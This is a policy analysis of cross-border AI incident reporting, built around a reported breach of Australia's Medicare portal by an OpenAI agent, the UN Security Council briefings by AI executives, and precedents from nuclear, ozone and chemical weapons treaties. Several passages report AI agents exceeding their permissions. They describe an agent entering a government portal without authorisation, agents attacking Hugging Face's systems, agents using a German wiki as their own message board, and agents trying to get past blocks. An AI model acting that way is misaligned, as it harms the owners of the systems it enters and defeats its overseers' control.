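Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" and that emailing a public mailbox was also unacceptable. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have handled its response better. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese then said the company had been very constructive and open since the breach came to light. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response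 to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company also promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

The Australian government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from the mailbox to the prime minister's office. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks and were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one.

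### Why Australia had to rely on OpenAI

Few countries without a major frontier developer are better equipped than Australia. It belongs to the international network of testing institutes and has its own AI Safety Institute, as well as a signals intelligence agency that helped investigate the breach. None of these bodies could see what an unreleased model was doing inside an American company. Services Australia might have spotted the intruder in its own records, but nothing in the published timeline suggests it did. Even if it had, it might not have been able to link the intruder to OpenAI.

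Suppose the agent had instead entered a health ministry's website in a low-income country with no incident-response team, that is, no staff assigned to receive reports of attacks, investigate them and repair the damage. Like Australia, the ministry would have known nothing about the breach until 10 September.

OpenAI would then have needed an address to write to. If the ministry had no security mailbox, the email might have gone to a general inbox and stayed there for months. An official who did open it would have seen an unexpected message from a foreign company that reported a security flaw in the ministry's server and offered to help, as many scams do.

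Even if the official had believed the email, the ministry would have struggled to check it. Services Australia used a 24-hour cyber security centre, specialists who test systems by attacking them, and help from the intelligence agency. The ministry would have had to hire a consultant or accept OpenAI's assurance that the agent had taken no patient records.

Albanese could also speak to Altman directly and announce the breach while world leaders were meeting in New York. OpenAI published its apology five days later. A small country's president might have found it harder to get a call or an apology. At best the ministry would have had only OpenAI's version of events, and at worst it would never have learned of the breach.

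### The gap in the law

No law seems to have clearly required OpenAI to notify Australia. The main candidates all miss this case in some way:

- Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act puts reporting duties on owners and operators of infrastructure, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). They have 12 hours to report an incident with a significant impact and 72 hours for a lesser one, according to a submission published by the Department of Home Affairs. If the portal were covered, Services Australia would owe the report.
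- The Privacy Act requires organisations to assess a suspected data breach within 30 days and to notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2024). It protects personal information, which the agent does not seem to have reached.
- The Cyber Security Act 2024 introduced compulsory reports of ransom payments, as the consultancy Protiviti (2025) explains. Nobody paid a ransom here.
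- American transparency laws would not cover incidents of this general kind, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog the Midas Project told Fortune (2026). California's law, as passed in 2025, also sends incident reports to a state office rather than to foreign governments.
- Incident reports under the EU AI Act go only to the Commission and EU member states.

The Australian laws are written on the assumption that the victim of a breach will be the first to know about it, but in this case the company that ran the intruder knew about it when the victim did not.

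Australia may still have had grounds to prosecute OpenAI for the access itself, which is separate from any duty to give notice. Several Australian AI experts called for prosecution. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

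### What Australia proposed

On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and said it had accepted them all. The reviewers wanted the government to consider compulsory AI safety reports, with fixed deadlines, on agents breaking into computer systems and other misaligned behaviour.

The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, or that refuse independent checks of their models. Ministers have not yet said how many hours or days "rapidly" means. The reviewers also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

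Another recommendation is to keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research and training in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. Australia can offer land, energy and rich customers, but this advice would be of little use to a poorer country such as Togo. If such a country passed the same notification law, a developer with no office or significant sales there might ignore it.

### A common definition and a shared channel

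Albanese announced the breach from New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). At a UN Security Council meeting the same day, Yoshua Bengio and Altman both called for better incident reporting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, proposed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.

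The definition determines what people report. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects news stories and checks them for actual or potential harm, such as injuries and violations of rights. The OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an AI-generated entry, concludes that a worldwide ChatGPT failure had not itself caused such harm. A definition that requires harm to have already occurred might also exclude the Medicare breach, whose direct effects Albanese later called minor. But the breach was a valuable warning about what such agents might do to a hospital.

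Other cases are harder to classify, such as when OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as their own message board. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but this incident did not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If each government sets its own reporting rules, a developer could have to report the same behaviour to the EU but not to Australia.

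Altman asked for systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately, and for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure could share information about new weaknesses and threats. A developer could use such a channel to warn a power company about a flaw before criminals heard of it. In Xinhua's report, neither Altman nor Bengio specified who would run the system, whether companies would have to use it, or which governments could take part. The choice of governments matters a great deal to poorer countries, because a channel limited to trusted partners could easily leave them out.

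Altman's proposal would also be more persuasive if OpenAI had acted differently that month. In early September the company said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems misbehave, but days later it reported the Medicare breach to a public mailbox.

### The US–China channel

Two days after the Security Council meeting, the White House announced that the United States and China would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government's version refers to "AI incidents". The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November.

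Before the summit, economic officials from both countries discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The announced terms are much thinner and do not define an incident, set a deadline, list what a message must contain or oblige either government to send one. The summit also ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) places the channel alongside faster work on military crisis communications, which suggests that one purpose is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

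Third countries receive nothing under these terms. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the deal "narrow" and expresses hope that such efforts might eventually come together in the UN's universal forums. Everyone would benefit if the channel prevented a conflict between two nuclear powers. But if an American agent entered a hospital network in Nairobi, Kenya would have no one to call through the channel, and Washington would have no duty under it to pass on a warning.

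### The 1986 nuclear convention

Governments have agreed on a broader duty to notify before. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion.

| | 1986 nuclear convention | US–China channel | Australia's planned law |
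|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | An AI incident, with no published definition | Cybersecurity incidents, with details to come |
| Who gives notice | The state with jurisdiction over the facility or activity | Either government, with no stated duty | The AI company |
| Who receives it | States that are or may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The other government | The Australian government |
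| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None stated | "Rapidly" |
| Contents | First the accident's nature, time and location; then available details such as its cause, the size of the release, the weather and protective measures | None stated | Not yet settled |

The IAEA has to pass notification of a nuclear accident on to its members and to any other state that may be affected, so a poor country can learn of an accident without being an ally of the country where it happened. Each party names a contact point, and the agency has to be reachable at all times. A government can mark details as confidential, but it still has to give the basic facts.

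The convention puts the duty to notify on states, but AI incidents start in companies. It covers privately owned nuclear plants because national law normally requires the operator to tell a regulator, which can then tell the world. Frontier AI has no reliable equivalent of that report to a regulator, so a treaty that copied only the 1986 text might require the US government to pass on an incident that OpenAI had never reported to it.

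An agent's activity may also be harder to detect than a nuclear accident. Sweden could measure radiation with its own instruments, so the Soviet Union could not hide the accident for long, but an agent's visit to a website may look like ordinary internet traffic. Radiation spreads with wind and water, which helps officials predict who is in danger, whereas an agent can enter a server in any country within seconds. Nuclear accidents are also rare enough that every government can be told about each one. If developers reported every small mistake by every agent, a ministry with one specialist would soon stop reading the notices.

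### A minimum rule, tested on the Australian dates

A workable rule would require the developer to notify the affected country directly. The deadlines could be the 12 and 72 hours used in Australia's infrastructure law. The other numbers in this draft are judgements about what seems feasible.

| Part of the rule | Minimum content | Result in the Australian case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer has reason to believe that its AI system, without permission, reached non-public data or changed or disrupted a computer system abroad, including during training and testing | Met, although the agent apparently saw no personal records |
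| Duty to look | The developer checks the records of agents with internet access within 30 days | OpenAI should have found the breach by 19 July |
| Deadline | First notice within 72 hours, or 12 if the intrusion is continuing; a full report within 30 days | Notice by 22 July, 50 days earlier than the actual email |
| Recipient | A contact point that each country registers, plus a shared international body that telephones if nobody confirms receipt within 12 hours | A call on the afternoon of 10 September, about a day before staff found the email |
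| Contents | When it happened, which system the agent entered, what it read or changed, whether the danger continues, how to fix it, and a named engineer to contact | OpenAI's email contained some of this and offered more |
| Secrets | No model weights or training methods; governments use the notice only to protect systems and investigate the incident; a public summary follows once the repair is complete | Australia could have protected the portal without learning how OpenAI trains models |

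Without the duty to look, the 72 hours would have started on 12 August at the latest, and notice would have been due by 15 August, only 26 days before the actual email. A deadline that starts with discovery also rewards a company for not checking. OpenAI could reasonably reply that 30 days is very little time to search billions of runs, but automatic checks could narrow the search to agents that had tried to get past a block. Even a 45-day limit would have put the notice more than a month earlier.

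The trigger should also keep the number of notices manageable. Before it entered the Medicare portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Under the draft rule, OpenAI would not have had to report this attempt within 72 hours. It could instead include such near misses in a regular summary, which researchers would find useful.

A promise to use notices only for certain purposes would encourage companies to report early. Australia's Cyber Security Act already gives some such protection to information that companies share with the government. The protection should not become immunity, however, and prosecutors should remain free to use evidence they obtain in other ways. A notice could also leak before the repair is finished and help criminals break in, which is a good reason to keep the first message short and send it only to the affected country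 and the shared body.

The rule would not have fixed the nine-day delay inside the Australian government, though a phone call to the right office might have shortened it.

Enforcement would be simplest if the United States and China wrote the duty to notify into their own laws. If they refused, the EU or Australia could require developers, as a condition of selling AI in their markets, to notify any country their systems had broken into. The EU could then fine a developer that ignored Togo's law. The American government would probably object, and it might want to examine each notice first, as it did with new models before British testers received them. The developer could send it a copy at the same time as it notified the affected country, without waiting for approval.

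A government with no incident-response team would also need help after receiving the warning. Governments adopted a second convention on the same day as the 1986 notification convention, which lets a country ask the IAEA and other states for assistance after a nuclear accident. The shared body for AI incidents would need engineers it could send to a ministry or put on a video call, preferably soon enough that the developer's staff would not be the only people who understood what had happened.

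## The company briefings to the UN Security Council in September 2026

Sam Altman made his proposals on incident reporting at a UN Security Council briefing on 23 September 2026, where members made statements but did not vote. The Council is responsible for international peace and security. It has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every country in the UN, although Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto them. At the briefing, the heads of three American AI companies asked governments for common standards and better ways to check what AI models can do. The American government replied that it did not want global governance of AI.

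### How a company gets to address the Council

Rule 39 of the Council's procedures lets it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information or other help. The Council's president invoked the rule at an earlier meeting on AI, according to the official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2024). Executives invited under the rule brief the Council much as expert witnesses would, but they are not under oath and have no vote or part in drafting resolutions.

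France held the Council's rotating presidency in September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The Council deals with threats to peace and security, so France had to make the case that AI was one. The Center on International Cooperation reports that France argued AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

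The September 2026 meeting was the Security Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Britain had earlier convened a formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened another in December 2024 (Security Council Report, 2025, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier developer Anthropic, briefed the 2023 meeting.

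Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, spoke first. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed in person, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, but OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems that summer. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

Two Chinese developers were also supposed to speak. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek would brief the Council, and *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) added Moonshot. However, a French official quoted in *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) listed only Bengio and the three American executives, and a Chinese-language report by Xinhua, China's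 state news agency, named the same four after the meeting. Xinhua is unlikely to have left out a Chinese speaker, so neither company seems to have briefed the Council. It is unclear whether they declined or sent somebody to listen.

The Council heard only from companies subject to American law, although Chinese developers make many of the downloadable models that poorer countries are likely to use.

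### What the executives asked for

Altman said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), monitor it and keep it safe. According to Xinhua, he also wanted countries to agree on standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are.

Amodei proposed three areas for cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
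- evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess frontier models and check that others are keeping their commitments
- global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a notification system for serious incidents

Delangue wanted a rule requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He argued that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely private. He thought the greatest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

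Some of these requests would cost the speaker's own company much more than others.

| Request | Speaker | Likely effect on the speaker's company |
|---|---|---|
| No new system without strong evidence of safety | Altman | Large if an outsider judges the evidence, small if OpenAI does |
| Common standards for measuring and testing models | Altman and Amodei | None until a government makes them compulsory or the company adopts them |
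| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Small, since Anthropic already forbids this use |
| Systems that let states evaluate models and verify commitments | Amodei | Large, since Anthropic would have to give states access to its models and probably its records |
| Compulsory sharing of agent traces | Delangue | Small, since the rule would mostly affect companies that run more powerful agents |

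The ban on biological weapons is the easiest to support, partly because much of it already exists. A 1972 treaty bans these weapons, and a Security Council resolution from 2004 requires every state to stop private groups from making them. A new agreement would add more if it required developers to test whether their models could help someone make such a weapon.

Amodei's proposal on evaluation is the most valuable for a country without a frontier developer, if "states" includes countries such as Kenya. It could let these countries test models before release, or even see some internal information. If only states with advanced laboratories could take part, Kenya would still have to trust other governments.

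Delangue had a commercial interest in his proposals, because Hugging Face benefits when more developers share their models. But the traces he wanted developers to share could have helped Australia understand what OpenAI's agent had done. Developers would reasonably want to remove private data and working attack methods from them first.

Altman and Amodei also said their companies would slow down if safety required it. Both had recently called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing development until safety research and independent oversight catch up. Both companies then released new models within about a week, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases may have been consistent with the promise if the companies judged those models safe, but outsiders had no agreed test for checking whether the companies were keeping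 it.

Bengio told the Council that competition does not leave companies without a choice. He called the race "the product of choices" and said the companies could already slow down. He also called for governments to license frontier AI. In July, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, had said that recommendations would politicise its work. Recommending a policy to the Security Council makes it hard to keep his role as co-chair separate from his role as a policy advocate.

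### How governments responded

Britain and France largely welcomed the warnings. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were "telling us in stark terms that it cannot be left to them" to prevent a disaster (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He wanted governments to improve accident prevention and make AI companies more transparent. France's Barrot compared AI to atomic energy and urged states to write common rules within the UN.

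Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said concern about controlling AI was no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He accepted international discussion but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies and partners a share of the technology's benefits. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" attempts to regulate AI globally. Trump said his country was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

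China took the opposite position, at least in public. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and for equal attention to development and safety. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as a call for shared global governance. China risks little by supporting global rules that the United States is likely to block, so its position does not show whether it would let foreign inspectors into DeepSeek.

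Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. It also insisted that any international dialogue be between governments and proceed by consensus. Requiring consensus would let Russia block an agreement, and limiting the dialogue to governments would let companies take part as guests at most.

Seven of the Council's ten elected members were from Africa, Asia and Latin America: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. They received much less attention. Xinhua's Chinese-language report summarised only the statements by the five permanent members, and Borenstein and Peltz quoted only American, British and French ministers or officials from the meeting. Pakistan's foreign minister gave the best-known response from the seven, a warning about who would control access to AI if development slowed. Congo's prime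 minister discussed AI in the General Assembly that day and supported the UN Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building.

### The home-state problem

Altman and Amodei can ask for international rules, but they cannot accept them on behalf of the United States. Suppose Kenya and 30 other countries take up Amodei's proposal and draft an agreement that lets every member evaluate frontier models. Anthropic supports it, but only states can join. If the United States refuses, the agreement does not bind it, so Kenya cannot use the agreement to demand that the US government open an American company's servers. The United States could also veto any attempt to impose the same rule through the Security Council.

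Anthropic might then offer access voluntarily, but its home state can obstruct this too, as the White House did with British testers that month. Kenya would probably not be treated any better.

In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Pakistani digital rights campaigner Nighat Dad says that "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them" control the brakes on AI. Chesterman (2026) explains in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states control markets, infrastructure, important supplies and the legal existence of companies, while developers decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. An international rule on frontier AI needs both states and developers, and either can delay it.

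This arrangement can also suit a company. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. A chief executive can win praise for requesting a global standard and lose nothing if the White House is certain to refuse it. This does not show that Altman or Amodei was insincere. A better test of their sincerity is whether their companies support binding rules in Washington, where they have more influence than Kenya does, and do what they can without a treaty.

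OpenAI could publish test results in Kiswahili, let Kenyan testers study a model as soon as it goes on sale, and promise to notify any country whose systems its agents enter. The US government has not publicly forbidden any of this. Other governments also have some power. The EU, for example, can set conditions for selling a model in its market whether or not Washington agrees. The home-state problem is most serious for unreleased models and for countries whose markets a developer can afford to lose.

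### Did the companies gain influence without accountability?

Some people worry about the reverse problem, in which companies speak directly to governments and shape the rules without answering to any public. The briefing partly supports this concern. Miliband endorsed the executives' warning and soon linked it to his government's plans. Journalists quoted the executives at length, while most of the Council's elected members went almost unnoticed. Amodei also used part of his time to mention an Anthropic discovery that might help with gene therapy, and said the company believed it had the industry's best safety record.

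An executive who briefs the Council does not have to provide documents or be cross-examined. A parliament can often summon a witness again and compare the answers, but the Council has no regular procedure for checking a year later whether Altman's company has kept its promises.

But the executives got much more attention than power. They could not vote, and the government with the most authority over their companies rejected the kind of rules they wanted. Bengio, who spoke first, had already disputed their account of the race. Delangue then described how OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, with Altman in the room. The executives' remarks were also public, unlike much of what companies tell ministers.

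Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the UN panel and Dialogue, made the opposite complaint. Two days before the briefing, Stokel-Walker quoted him as saying that technology companies "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" for the UN's discussions of AI. Keeping the companies out would not fix this, and governments would lose a chance to question the people who know most about frontier models.

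The Council could ask more of the companies it invites in future, for example by having each one answer written questions from all 15 members within 30 days and publish the replies. Liberia might then ask OpenAI whether the company's agents had entered any Liberian systems, which would be more useful than hearing another general speech about humanity's future.

### What other governments said that week

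The leaders of almost every UN member also spoke in the General Assembly's annual debate. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. A mention may be a single sentence, so the count measures attention to AI rather than agreement about it.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the West and China. Many of these governments wanted a say in the rules for AI. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI and called a common legal framework "long overdue". Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI would affect every state and "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

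South Africa asked for an African role in setting the rules and linked this to the continent's minerals. Congo did the same with cobalt, of which it is by far the world's largest producer. Minerals could give bargaining power to countries without a frontier developer, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so Congo's leverage over a company such as OpenAI is indirect.

Access to AI was another common concern. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. South Korea, which is rich and has its own AI industry, proposed a global hub to spread the basic benefits of AI.

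Several governments were wary of too much caution. Nigeria's vice president said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and use them according to its own priorities. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went furthest, promising not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives.

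The same treaty could hardly satisfy both Türkiye and Argentina. Even without American opposition, a UN convention would have to reconcile governments that want strict common rules with others that see such rules as a threat to their development.

A group of mostly richer countries was more specific about frontier risk. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and suggested exploring a new international institution. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch.

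### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

If development stopped today, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their most capable models, while a company in Lahore might need permission to build one as good. The governments with the best testers would decide what counted as safe. They could refuse a Pakistani company for reasons nobody in Pakistan could check, and their own companies would benefit.

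The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uncomfortable precedent. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and barred all other members from acquiring any. Pakistan never joined and has long complained that the system discriminates. Supporters of the treaty can reply that the world is much safer with a few nuclear powers than with dozens.

Access to AI is already restricted in some ways, even without a slowdown. The United States limits exports of advanced chips, and its government has influenced who gets new models early. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Delangue told the Council Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restrictive. A hospital in Karachi could face the same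 difficulty during an attack, and might have no staff who know which other model to try.

The best reply is that a well-designed slowdown would fall almost entirely on the leading companies. Pakistan has no frontier developer, so its companies could keep using existing models and building their own while OpenAI and Anthropic waited, which would narrow the gap. Pakistan would also have more time to train testers and repair its computer systems before more dangerous models arrived. Continuing at full speed would not widen access either, because the same few companies and governments would still decide who gets it.

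How well this reply works depends on how the slowdown is designed. A rule against training any model above a fixed level of ability would not affect Pakistan's companies today but would stop them when they reached that level. A fairer rule would let any developer continue after passing the same safety test, and would help those that could not afford the test. The slowdown would also have to cover models that companies use privately. If it only delayed public releases, OpenAI could keep improving its models and using them for research while everyone else waited.

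Countries such as Pakistan would also need a say in when the slowdown ended. Otherwise Dar's objection would remain strong, since the leading companies and their home states could decide alone when the danger had passed.

### What has followed by December 2026

The United States agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents two days after the Security Council meeting. It seems willing to make a limited deal with its main rival but not to accept rules that all governments help to write.

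In October the UN launched an initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The UN's panel and Dialogue both exclude military uses. The Security Council discussed technology and war again on 24 November, when Secretary-General António Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future", quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

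In the same debate, Guterres repeated his July call for common baselines and shared methods for checking risks, and asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. The executives had asked for common standards two months earlier, and he was still asking governments to agree on them. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said companies must also be held accountable, as they are in aviation and medicine.

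Britain hopes to make progress through the G20, a group of large economies that it will lead in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that AI would be central to the British presidency and that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Pakistan and Kenya are not members, though the African Union's seat represents Kenya indirectly.

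A G20 text would not be legally binding, and the group normally works by consensus, so the American government could still block or weaken it. Britain may have a better chance of winning agreement on common ways to measure what models can do than on limits on building them. American developers have asked for shared measurements, and the American government could accept them without giving any international body control over its companies.

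Governments could also use the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Oweke pointed out that any member can propose a resolution there without waiting for the UN to review its panel and Dialogue. Finland and Norway could turn their appeal into a resolution, and Pakistan could ask them to add protections against gatekeeping. The resolution would not bind OpenAI or the United States, but each government would have to vote on a specific text.

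## How the ozone and chemical weapons treaties included industry and poorer countries

Two older treaties, unlike a General Assembly resolution, bind the governments that join them, which then pass laws that bind companies. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and international inspectors visit private factories to check that nobody is making them. A minority of countries had most of the industry and expertise covered by each treaty, but almost every country joined and got a vote.

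### Industry experts on the ozone panel

Governments that wanted to cut CFCs had to know which substitutes worked and what they would cost, and the companies that made refrigerants and refrigerators knew most about this. Since 1990 governments have drawn on that knowledge through the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, the panel has about 18 to 22 members, supported by committees of about 20 people each. About half of them are supposed to come from developing countries. Governments nominate the panel's members and appoint them for up to four years at a time.

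Members can work for companies with a stake in the subject, and the panel's 2024 progress report includes a disclaimer that covers their employers. But they serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a company or a government. Like members of the UN's AI panel, they do not recommend policy.

Their rules on conflicts of interest are much more detailed than the AI panel's. Every year, members must disclose jobs, shares, patents and research grants that might affect their judgement, and they must report any change within 30 days. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. A member may keep a commercial secret, but must say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on that subject. If the member and the co-chairs cannot agree about a conflict, three-quarters of the panel can vote to exclude the member from that work.

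The panel works by consensus but must report minority views, which the UN's AI panel did not do in its first report. It meets only in English and admits no observers, so an expert from Togo may find it harder to take part than one from Canada. Still, a ministry in Togo with no chemists can read an assessment of a new refrigerant written by people who make such products and people from countries that import them.

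### Later deadlines and limits on trade

Developing countries had done little of the damage to the ozone layer and did not want to pay for repairing it. Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. Later changes to the treaty still gave developing countries more time. Rich countries stopped making CFCs by 1996, apart from a few exempt uses, and developing countries by 2010. The 1987 text also let producers exceed their limits by up to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries, so a country without a CFC factory could keep its hospital refrigerators running.

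Article 4 put pressure on countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to restrict exports to them. A non-member could avoid the import ban if it kept to the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it.

China and India still stayed out at first, joining in 1991 and 1992 after members agreed to pay developing countries' costs. Both had a strong bargaining position because hundreds of millions of their people were likely to buy refrigerators in the following decades. If those refrigerators had used CFCs, cuts elsewhere would have achieved much less.

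### The Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of complying with the ozone treaty. It has paid to close or convert factories, train technicians and customs officers, and set up national ozone offices. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports a total of $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries.

The budgets since 1991 add up to more, about $6.2 billion, but governments count some money twice when they carry it over from one budget to the next. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set a record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. About $429 million of this came from the previous period and $11 million from interest, leaving about $526 million for governments to contribute.

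Before governments negotiate each three-year budget, the technical panel estimates how much money developing countries need. It published its estimate for 2027 to 2029 in May 2026, and governments were due to settle the amount in November (IISD, 2026). A poorer country can therefore argue for money using an assessment it did not have to produce.

The record budget averages about $322 million a year, slightly less than the low estimate for the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI.

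### How the Fund's committee votes

A committee of seven developing countries and seven richer ones runs the Multilateral Fund. Each group chooses its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. The Fund pays the travel costs of members from developing countries.

According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the votes from each group. When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group.

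If six developing and four richer countries on the committee vote for a $2 million grant to convert a refrigerator factory, the grant passes because it has ten votes and a majority of each group.

If all seven developing countries and three richer ones support the grant, the total is again ten, but the grant fails because three is not a majority of seven. Four members of either group can block any decision, so the donors cannot decide by themselves how to spend the money.

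The 1987 ozone treaty gave more weight to countries that used more of the chemicals it restricted. Cancelling a planned 50% cut, for example, required the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for two-thirds of all consumption. In 1990, governments replaced this kind of weighting with a requirement that majorities of both developed and developing countries approve later changes to the limits.

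Members of the ozone treaty have since ended nearly all production of the original ozone-damaging chemicals. Substitutes also became cheaper, so some parts of the treaty's design may not have been necessary.

### How the chemical industry helped to write a treaty

Part of the American chemical industry had made chemical weapons during the First World War and lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 ban on their use. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why the industry later reversed its position. The main trade association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began supporting talks on a full ban in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, and opposing a ban would have damaged their reputation. They also preferred to influence a treaty early rather than have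 to accept one written by others.

The industry also wanted limits on inspections. In 1987 the association urged the American government to protect business secrets and opposed any expansion of the planned checks, according to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide written during the talks.

At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, 66 governments met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Many developing countries had been suspicious of the conference, and a group of them warned Australia and the United States, which had arranged it, not to use it to promote export controls. The companies then issued a joint statement that supported a ban on chemical weapons and called for free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Free trade suited developing countries that wanted to import technology and companies that wanted to sell it.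 The industry also set up a forum to advise the negotiators in Geneva, though only governments could agree the treaty.

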